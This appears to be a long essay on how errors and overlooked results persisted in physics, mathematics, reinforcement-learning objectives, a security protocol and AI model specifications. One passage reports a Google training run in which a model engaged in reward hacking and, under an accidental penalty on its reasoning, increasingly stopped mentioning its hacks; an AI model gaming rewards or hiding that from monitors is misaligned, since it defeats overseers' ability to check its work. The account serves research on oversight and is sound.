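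Schlattmann and Vogl (2026), in *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field*, review the competing explanations. One is astronomy, above all the discovery of quasars, extremely bright and distant objects that seemed to require very strong gravity. But the cosmologist James Peebles dates the revival of experiments on gravity to a programme that Robert Dicke announced at Chapel Hill in 1957, six years before astronomers recognised what quasars were. Another explanation is funding, first from two wealthy Americans, Roger Babson and Agnew Bahnson, who paid for gravity research when it was still marginal, and then from the military. Other historians point to new theory. In 1954 Aleksei Petrov, working in Kazan, classified the possible kinds of spacetime curvature. Pirani applied this classification to gravitational waves, and it later helped Roy Kerr find the solution for a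 rotating black hole.

Historians have more recently stressed how scattered the research had been. Cosmologists, mathematicians and people trying to unify gravity with electromagnetism all used Einstein's theory but seldom read one another's work. Conferences in Bern in 1955, Chapel Hill in 1957 and Royaumont in 1959 brought them together, and young researchers then carried problems and methods between centres as students and postdocs. Roberto Lalli and colleagues mapped who published with whom and found that one large connected network formed between 1959 and 1960, before the discovery of quasars. The astronomical discoveries therefore cannot have created the community, though they gave it many more problems to work on.

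Goenner (2016), in *A Golden Age of General Relativity?*, objects that there was no renaissance to explain. In two bibliographies he counts roughly 12 papers a year from 1925 to 1955 and about 15 a year in the following decade. He lists important results from every period, and argues that the conferences of the 1950s took place because there was finally money for them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American physics as a whole grew fast. Between 1964 and 1970 the number of physicists with doctorates rose by 60 percent, and the number in astrophysics and relativity rose from 65 to 257, which was still only 1.5 percent of the total.

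Goenner is right that the people who announced a golden age had not counted anything first, but his own figures for the earlier period fit the low-water mark well. He reports that physics publications as a whole doubled about every 15 years. If the number of relativity publications stayed constant from 1925 to 1955 while physics grew fourfold, relativity's share fell by about three quarters. Schlattmann and Vogl reply that steady growth cannot explain why separate lines of research joined up when they did. *On the Utility of Textbooks in Understanding the Renaissance of General Relativity* (Lessel 2026) gives some support to both sides. The classic textbooks had almost no new editions between 1925 and the end of the Second World War, but new editions and translations began to appear well before the Bern conference, so interest was growing before the network formed.

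A scattered field loses results even when somebody derives them correctly. Brinkmann published plane waves without singularities in 1925, and Lemaître removed the singularity at the Schwarzschild radius in 1933, but few of the people who needed either result knew about it. By 1960 results were less likely to be lost this way. Kruskal, who worked on plasma physics, had found his coordinates but not published them, and John Wheeler of Princeton wrote them up and sent them to a journal under Kruskal's name. In the same years that the network formed, physicists generally came to accept that the Schwarzschild radius is regular. This suggests that the community helped, but funding and the number of physicists also grew in those years, so the timing alone does not show that the community made the difference.

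### Penrose's theorem

Roger Penrose's career combined several of these causes. He trained as a mathematician, spent 1959 to 1961 at Princeton and Syracuse on a NATO fellowship, and began studying collapsing stars after quasars had made them an urgent topic. Oppenheimer and Snyder had shown in 1939 that a perfectly round ball of dust collapses to a singularity. In 1963 the Soviet physicists Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov argued that such singularities arise only in specially arranged cases.

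Penrose's 1965 proof starts with a closed surface that emits a flash of light. Normally the part of the flash that travels outwards spreads over a growing area. Inside the Schwarzschild radius, even the outgoing light moves inwards, so the areas of both parts shrink. Penrose called a surface with this property a *trapped surface*. Because both areas are strictly shrinking, a slight irregularity in the star cannot reverse the shrinking, so the proof does not need perfect symmetry.

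Let A be the area of a small patch of the flash. If energy is never negative, Einstein's equations imply

(√A)″ ≤ 0

where the double prime is the second derivative along the light ray. So √A can only curve downwards, as √(FG) did in the plane wave that misled Einstein and Rosen. On a trapped surface √A is already falling at the start, so it reaches zero within a finite distance, and neighbouring rays cross, provided that they last that long.

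Suppose that every ray goes on for ever. The region that the trapped surface can affect has a boundary, and a ray stays on this boundary only until it crosses its neighbours. The boundary therefore consists of finite pieces of light ray, is finite in size and has no edge. Tracing each of its points back in time places the whole boundary inside the space that existed before the collapse, without overlaps. If that space was infinite, this is impossible, for the same reason that a closed loop cannot lie along an infinite straight line without doubling back on itself. At least one ray must therefore end.

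Penrose defined a singularity by a path that comes to an end rather than a coefficient that becomes infinite. This definition does not mention coordinates, so the old confusion cannot arise. His theorem does not show that the curvature becomes infinite or that a horizon hides the place where the path ends, though people often suppose it does. Still, Lifshitz and Khalatnikov had withdrawn their claim by 1970. In this case, the same three-page paper contained both a new derivation and a better interpretation.

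### Proofs and counterexamples found by machine

The equations for the flow of a fluid such as water are older than Maxwell's. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes gave them their present form in the first half of the nineteenth century:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u, which describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, can sharpen differences in speed, while viscosity smooths them out. Setting ν to zero gives the equations Leonhard Euler published in 1757. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning develop infinite speeds in a finite time.

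On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a flow can blow up. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians, had found the singularity, and that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof uses the force term f, which is part of the official problem. According to Scientific American, most experts left this term out when they wrote the problem down because they assumed it did not affect whether a flow blows up. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that it might offer a way to prove blowup. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) credits their work as the basis for similar results on the Euler equations with an outside force, which Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released the same week.

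On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Computers can check both proofs. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. The proof starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats on ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to that approximation.

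A property of the equations explains why such a flow blows up. If u(x,t) is a solution without a force, so is λu(λx, λ²t) for any number λ. Take λ = 2, and suppose that the flow turns after one second into a copy of itself at half the size and twice the speed. The next copy takes a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many doublings of the speed then fit into

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

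These delays are weak evidence about anyone's intuition. Experts had foreseen the general strategy for the unforced equations but could not carry it out. By contrast, they had looked at the force term for a quarter of a century and dismissed it.

In the case of the Jacobian conjecture, most of the difficulty lay in the search. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take several complex numbers to equally many others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian of a map is the determinant of its derivatives, and if it is not zero at a point, one can undo the map close to that point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map, so no two points ever have the same image. With one variable this is obvious, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. In July 2026 a counterexample in three variables, which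 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find, appeared in Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With w = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

- w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes.

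Finding the counterexample is far harder than checking it, as with the factors of 2,491. The Jacobian of a map of this degree can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero, while each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the example. The counterexample looked like a miracle at first, but other mathematicians then explained it geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation so that fewer steps depend on unexplained coincidences. In July the conjecture was still open for two variables.

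Computers have also checked proofs that mathematicians already accepted. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that the list of them is complete. Their proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under the company's mathematicians and engineers, translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were misprints, mistakes in tables and forgotten conditions, but 34 departures from the published proofs were more serious. The largest concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues replaced the faulty argument with a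 different one for the same result in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof in Lean establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. OpenAI's September theorem answers the Clay problem as written, but most specialists had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. That case took a different proof, which came two months later.

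People may also learn very little from a proof. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how far people had "digested" them. He put the Euler proof first because it was written for human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper came second because it still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, came last because it existed only as an enormous Lean file. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned on Mastodon that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Mathematicians wanted the problem solved mainly for the methods they expected to learn on the way. The answer itself matters little to engineers, who already know how well their simulations of fluids work.

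Such tools would probably have shortened some of the earlier delays if someone had asked the right questions. A program could have determined at once whether Einstein's static universe is stable, and could have found Park's few lines of algebra showing that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. But Einstein did not ask about stability, and hardly anyone before Herbert asked about copying. The successes of 2026 began with questions that people had already stated precisely. Gavin Lowe also began with a precise question in the 1990s, when he used a model checker to find an attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

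Checking by computer would not have shortened other delays. Gullstrand and Painlevé had a regular form of Schwarzschild's solution in 1921, and a computer could only have confirmed that it satisfied Einstein's equations, which they already knew. Frege wrote out his proofs so fully that a proof checker would have found little wrong with them, and only a search for contradictions would have found Russell's. Even that search would have found nothing wrong with von Neumann's theorem, because the theorem does follow from its assumptions. Verifying it by computer would have given physicists one more reason to believe that hidden variables were impossible.

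## Training objectives that their users misread

Engineers who train AI systems write down an objective, let software work out how to improve it, and look at the results. They rarely try to prove anything. In two well-known cases, the software followed something other than the gradient of the written objective, and in a third, a published proof that a training method works was wrong. Specialists took between about one and fifteen years to notice these problems, although most of the mathematics is first-year calculus.

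A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. The *gradient* of an objective is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the objective changes as that parameter increases. Training usually means repeatedly nudging every parameter in proportion to its slope.

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a game-playing program acts in a series of steps and receives a *reward*, a number, after each one. Its *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it chooses actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, such as one game. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which turns the return into

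r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Discounting makes estimates less noisy, because distant rewards depend on many things besides the current action.

### A policy gradient that is the gradient of nothing

In 1999 Richard Sutton and three colleagues published the policy gradient theorem. For the discounted return, it gives the gradient as the average over episodes of

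Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, and aₜ is the action it takes. Q is the expected discounted return from that step on. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely, so actions with a high Q become more common.

The discount appears twice in this formula, once inside Q and once as the outer factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to actions late in the episode. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the first action's weight. Most programs keep the discount inside Q but drop the outer factor, so late actions count as much as early ones.

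That can be a reasonable choice, since few real tasks call for a discounted return, and Sutton and Andrew Barto have argued for abandoning it as an objective. But many papers went on describing the shortened formula as the gradient of the discounted return. Philip Thomas pointed out in 2014 that it is not, and left open whether it is the gradient of some other objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020; first posted in 2019) showed that in general it is not the gradient of any objective.

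Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 and the other ends the episode. In state 2, one action earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set the probabilities of the better action in the two states through the function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises from 0 to 1. The shortened formula gives the update

- for θ₁: γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂)
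- for θ₂: σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. At θ = (0,0) each σ is 0.5 and each σ′ is 0.25, so with γ = 0.5 the update is (0.0625, 0.125). The discounted return is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and its true gradient is (0.0625, 0.0625). Without discounting, the gradient would be (0.125, 0.125). The update therefore takes its θ₁ part from one objective and its θ₂ part from the other.

No third objective can fit both parts of the update. If the update were a gradient, its θ₂ part would change with θ₁ at the same rate as its θ₁ part changes with θ₂, because both rates would be the same second derivative of the objective. Here the rates are 0.0625 and 0.03125. Equivalently, a gradient adds up to zero around any closed loop, but this update adds up to 0.03125 times the area of a small square when followed around its edge.

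In this example the update is harmless, since both parts are positive and both returns go up. A second example ends badly. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing "left" in every state, and the rewards are:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always right | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

When γ is 0, Q contains only the immediate reward. The first choice then pushes p up with strength 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down with strength 4p(1 − p). The outer factor, γ¹ = 0, would have removed the second push. Without that factor, the net push is downwards for every p, and the policy approaches "always right", which is the worst possible policy with or without discounting.

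Nota and Thomas used γ = 0 for simplicity and say similar examples exist for values of 0.99 or more if the task is long. Their example uses a single parameter for all states, and something similar happens whenever an agent cannot tell two situations apart or a neural network computes the policy.

They also reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms lack explicit outer discounting, and only the paper on SAC acknowledged it. That paper noted that such methods usually discount only the rewards, but added that they optimise average reward instead, which overstated what Thomas had shown in 2014. Two other papers made false claims about gradients. One of them introduced A3C, an algorithm that set records on Atari games, and had been cited 2,859 times by February 2020. It called the shortened formula an unbiased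 estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return.

In October 2026 Nota and Thomas issued a corrected version of their paper. It revises some mathematical statements, a figure and the discussion of earlier work, but keeps the main result and the counterexamples. It stresses that the theorem covers only the plain update, with fresh data and exact values of Q. The eight complete algorithms add other elements, such as stored data or a bonus for randomness, so the theorem does not establish how they behave.

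Nota, one of the same researchers, partly defended the method in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022). The paper treats the shortened formula as an inaccurate gradient of the undiscounted return and shows that the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-state example the error is 0.125 × (1 − γ), which is 0.0625 for γ = 0.5 and 0.00125 for γ = 0.99. If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the training steps shrink, the method has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent. However, the constant can be very large in long tasks, and the guarantees do not cover training with a fixed γ below 1.

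The proof that the shortened formula is not a gradient needs only the equality of mixed second derivatives, which Hermann Schwarz proved in 1873. Researchers could have derived it in 1999, but no one published the mismatch for fifteen years, and settling the question took another five. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for losses that give the exact gradient of an intended objective, but their background section still omits the outer factor from the gradient of the discounted return. The omission has no effect when γ is 1, as it usually is in training language models.

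### A penalty that vanishes or changes direction

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and the text it writes is the action. They usually start from a model that already writes well, and too much training on a narrow reward can ruin it. Many therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π, ref)

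Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to a text y, then

KL(π, ref) = Σ π(y) L(y), where L(y) = log(π(y)/ref(y))

The order matters, since KL(ref, π) averages over the reference model's texts and generally gives a different number.

Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, so programs sample a few from the model and average L(y). Practitioners call this estimate K1. It is correct on average, and it seems natural to let the software differentiate it and follow the slope. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed why that fails. By the product rule, the slope of the divergence is

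Σ π′(y) L(y) + Σ π(y) L′(y)

where a prime marks the derivative with respect to a parameter. The sum on the left arises because training changes how often each text comes up. The software treats the sampled texts as given, so it computes only the sum on the right. But L′ = π′/π, so that sum equals Σ π′(y), the slope of the total probability. The total is always 1 and its slope is 0. On average, the penalty has vanished.

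Many programs use a less noisy estimate, K3, which adds a correction to K1:

K3 = L(y) + ref(y)/π(y) − 1

The correction averages to zero, so K3 is also a correct estimate of the divergence. Its derivative does not average to zero:

−Σ π(y) ref(y) π′(y)/π(y)² = −Σ ref(y) π′(y)/π(y)

This is the gradient of KL(ref, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The whole penalty now comes from a correction that was added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying the correction by any number λ leaves the estimate of the divergence correct but makes the penalty λ times as strong.

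An example with two possible outcomes shows the size of the mistake. Suppose the reference model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives the first one a probability p. The slope of the intended penalty is log(p/(1 − p)), and the slope of the swapped one is 1/(2(1 − p)) − 1/(2p):

| p | Intended slope | Slope from differentiating K1 | Slope from differentiating K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
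| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | 4.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 49.5 |

The intended and swapped penalties are almost the same close to the reference but very different further from it, and they lead to different policies. If the first outcome earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0 and β is 0.2, the intended objective is highest when the probability of the first outcome, p, is 0.993. Training with the swapped penalty settles at p = 0.91, and with no penalty p approaches 1.

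Tang and Munos, at Meta, found such code in widely used open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct. They also found it in the published pseudocode of GRPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1. They call it a bug. Zhang and colleagues, writing at about the same time, present the direction of the divergence as a design choice, but they too found a fault in GRPO's penalty. When GRPO trains a model on texts that a slightly older version of it wrote, the penalty lacks the weights needed to correct for the difference.

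The terminology adds to the confusion because Tang and Munos call KL(ref, π) the reverse divergence, while much of the literature uses that name for KL(π, ref).

A program can easily get the right gradient by subtracting K1 from the reward instead of differentiating it. The usual policy gradient formula then produces the sum on the left, which for K1 is the whole gradient. Differentiating half the square of L also works, because the gradient of that quantity is right on average even though the quantity itself is a biased estimate of the divergence.

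The comparison in Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested what this means in practice. They trained two models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, using K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct slope, stable training | No penalty on average, unstable in several runs |
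| K3 | Wrong slope, partial or complete collapse | Swapped penalty, stable training |

The collapse with K3 in the reward makes sense in the two-outcome example. The penalty's slope there is the intended slope minus the swapped slope, which is about −2.2 at p = 0.9. A penalty with a negative slope pushes the model further from the reference, when it is meant to keep the model close.

Putting K1 in the reward also produced better models than putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO does. For the Qwen model with β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues measured how far the trained models had moved from the reference and how varied their outputs were, but neither measurement explained the difference in scores.

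The policy gradient formula that exposes the mistake has been in textbooks for decades, yet more than a year passed between GRPO's publication and the note by Tang and Munos correcting it. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (June 2026) derived corrected losses again because common implementations were still biased. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, wrote that "nearly every GRPO implementation gets it wrong". This is one practitioner's judgement, not a count, and Verma's own earlier runs used whatever the libraries provided. By then several libraries offered the correct version as a setting, and at least one had dropped the KL term from its loss.

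Attempted fixes can also go wrong. TRL has an option that weights the KL term for each token (a word or part of a word) by a ratio of probabilities. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a setting that replaced the separate ratios with their average over the whole text, which again distorted the gradient. The training loss fell normally, and no measurement during training revealed the error.

### The convergence proof for Adam

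Adam is a method for updating a model's parameters once the software has computed the gradient. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in December 2014, and it soon became the most common way to train neural networks. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes, so parameters with steep and shallow slopes move at similar speeds.

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" (2014) included a proof that on convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum, Adam's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that the effective step size for each parameter never grows. But Adam divides each step by a measure of recent gradient sizes, so the effective step size can grow when recent gradients have been small.

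In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar published a counterexample with a single parameter x between −1 and 1. In one version of it, the slopes repeat in the order 3, −1, −1. They add up to +1 over each cycle, so the total loss is lowest at x = −1 and x should decrease. Adam keeps a running average v of the squared slopes, and in this example each new square gets a weight of 0.9:

v = 0.1 × (previous v) + 0.9 × (slope)²

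Once the pattern has settled, v is 8.2 after the steep slope, then 1.7, then 1.1. Adam divides each slope by √v and moves the other way:

| Slope | √v | Movement of x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The movements add up to +0.68 times the basic step size per cycle, so x climbs to 1, the worst point in the range. The steep slope enlarges its own divisor, which cancels most of its extra weight.

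Most people run Adam with a much longer memory, giving each new squared gradient a weight of 0.001. The divisor then hardly changes within a cycle, and x moves the right way. But Reddi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed settings in the usual range, Adam fails on some convex problem. They proposed a repaired method, AMSGrad, with a new proof. In 2019 Phuong Thi Tran and Le Trieu Phong found a mistake in that proof too, and corrected it. Frege's repair of Basic Law V had also failed, but nobody could fix the amended law.

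In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Reddi fixed Adam's settings before constructing each counterexample, whereas engineers tune the settings to the problem they have. They proved that, on a given problem, the original Adam converges at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the slope is zero, provided its memory is long enough. Kingma and Ba were therefore right that their method works, but for about three years its users relied on a proof that did not establish this.

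### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Engineers can also understand a formula and still run a different one. Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to find out how a model reached its answer and to look for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

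*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Under the intended objective, a model could avoid the penalty only by no longer taking shortcuts, but under the objective Google actually ran, it could also do so by no longer mentioning them.

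Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the accidental penalty caused the decline in mentions.

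This was a small run, not part of any production model, and Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The mistake was about which text the penalty covered. It didn't require anyone at Google to misunderstand a formula, and a mathematician who checked the intended objective would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Whether it matters if the methods work

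People usually answer these criticisms by saying that the methods worked anyway. A3C learned to play Atari games without the outer discount, DeepSeek built a leading model with the swapped penalty, and researchers used Adam to train much of modern AI while its proof was broken. Nota and Thomas concede that methods without the outer discount remain effective, and they call the reason an open question. An update can also be useful without being a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future rewards, does not generally follow a gradient either, but researchers have proved that it converges under suitable conditions.

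The reply defends the methods well but gives little support to anyone's intuition about them. Engineers try many variants and keep those that score well, so a method can succeed even if everyone who uses it is wrong about what it maximises. Testing exposed failures for engineers, much as daily use of Dirac's equation did for physicists, who soon noticed that his interpretation of it implied hydrogen was unstable.

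But testing catches only mistakes that affect something the engineers measure. A KL penalty is partly meant to protect abilities that the reward does not cover, so a run without it can score as well or better. When Shah and colleagues trained a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the runs with no penalty scored best on that task. In the Google run, anyone who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that the model was improving.

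A method's past success also depends on the conditions in which people used it. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the intended and swapped penalties gave nearly the same results because the model stayed close to its reference. They then trained a model of that size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the swapped one made little progress. They speculate that the difference might also matter in long training runs, where developers let a model move far from its starting point, but they did not test this.

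## Specifications with unseen consequences, from a security protocol to rules for AI models

The swapped KL penalty works about as well as the intended one while a model stays close to its reference, but the people using it had not stated that condition. Written specifications also depend on unstated conditions. People usually write them with a particular situation in mind, and a system that follows every line can still fail in a situation they did not consider. One such failure, in three short messages of a security protocol, went unnoticed for 17 years.

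### Three messages

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978, in a paper that, according to Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, set out the principles of the field. It lets two computers on a network, A and B, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. They also use *nonces*, random numbers that a participant makes up for a single session. In four of the protocol's seven steps, A and B fetch each other's public keys from a server. The other three are:

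1. A sends B a new nonce x and A's name, encrypted with B's key.
2. B sends A the nonce x and a new nonce y, encrypted with A's key.
3. A sends B the nonce y, encrypted with B's key.

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when x comes back, A concludes that B is there. Only A can decrypt the second message, so when y comes back, B concludes that it is talking to A.

Specialists did examine the protocol. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found that an attacker could replay old keys during the four steps that fetch public keys, an attack that is easy to prevent. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself published a logic for reasoning about security protocols and used it to argue that the protocol achieves its purpose.

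Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, published an attack in 1995. It needs a third participant, C, who is a legitimate user of the network but dishonest. A opens a session with C, and C uses it to impersonate A:

1. A sends C the nonce x and A's name, encrypted with C's key.
2. C decrypts this, encrypts it again with B's key and sends it to B, posing as A.
3. B replies with x and y, encrypted with A's key. C intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
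4. C passes the reply on to A unchanged.
5. A finds x in it, as expected, and sends y back to C, encrypted with C's key.
6. C decrypts y, encrypts it with B's key and sends it to B.

B now believes that A has opened a session with it, although A wanted to talk only to C. If B is a bank, C may be able to give orders about A's account.

C doesn't break any encryption, and A and B follow the protocol exactly. Only A can still decrypt B's reply. But B's conclusion also requires that A reveal y only to B. This fails because the protocol makes A send y to whoever A thinks produced it, and nothing in the second message shows who did.

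In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. Its authors had said they did not deal with untrustworthy participants, and one of their premises was that only A and B share y. The case therefore resembles von Neumann's theorem on hidden variables, where the conclusion follows from the premises but one premise can fail.

Lowe's repair adds B's name to the second message, which becomes x, y and B, encrypted with A's key. When C passes this on, A stops because it sees B's name where it expects C's.

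### Trying every sequence of steps

Lowe also showed how a computer can find the attack, using a program called FDR. FDR is a *model checker*, which checks every sequence of steps a system can take against a stated requirement. Most early work on automated protocol analysis went into special-purpose tools, as Meadows notes in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, but FDR was a general program that people had also used on databases and puzzles.

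Lowe described A, B and an intruder as three processes. The intruder can overhear or intercept any message and decrypt those encrypted with its own key. It can also build new messages from nonces it knows and replay encrypted parts it cannot read. The intruder is an ordinary user of the network, so A may open a session with it. Lowe required that B complete a session with A only if A had begun one with B. FDR found a sequence of eight events after which B could break this rule. It also found that the reverse, an intruder posing as B to A, is impossible. Such tests typically took less than two minutes.

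A search like this has to be finite, so Lowe allowed A and B only one session each. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in this small system, but a larger network might still have had one. Lowe ruled that out by hand. Suppose C is posing as A to B. To learn y, C must get A to decrypt B's message, so it must pass the message off as the reply in a session A has opened. The message contains B's name, so A accepts it only in a session with B. In that case A was trying to reach B, and B has made no mistake.

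This proof assumes, as Lowe stated, that nobody can guess a key or alter an encrypted message before replaying it. It does not cover the encryption methods that let an attacker cut an encrypted message into pieces that are still validly encrypted. Paulson explains that researchers in this field assume perfect encryption because they want to find attacks that bypass it. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) complained that all earlier proofs for the repaired protocol rested on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography". They proved the protocol secure when it uses standard encryption methods whose security had been proved.

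### Conflicts in the rules for AI models

AI companies also publish specifications, but in ordinary language. In 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. When instructions conflict, those from OpenAI outrank those from developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, users can set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

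In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that nobody can keep all the Spec's behaviours and their consequences in their head. Dozens of people have contributed text to it. The company compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases that specification writers had missed. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, and two more versions in which the user already favours one side. In one example, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats,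 that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly in favour. The standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement, and 1.5 or more counted as high. Six answers scored 3 and six scored 6 would just reach that level. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

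Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which had trained them all to follow the same Spec. If those five give very different answers and all of them break the Spec, there may be no answer that satisfies it. Three models judged compliance by majority vote, and "fail" in this table includes answers they found ambiguous:

| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
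|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the last group more finely and found that all five models failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

Some of these requests exposed a contradiction in the Spec. A user may ask for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. Refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions" and answering breaks the safety principles, while the list of forbidden content doesn't mention the risk. Other requests showed that the Spec was too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. All their answers complied with the Spec, although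 some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative.

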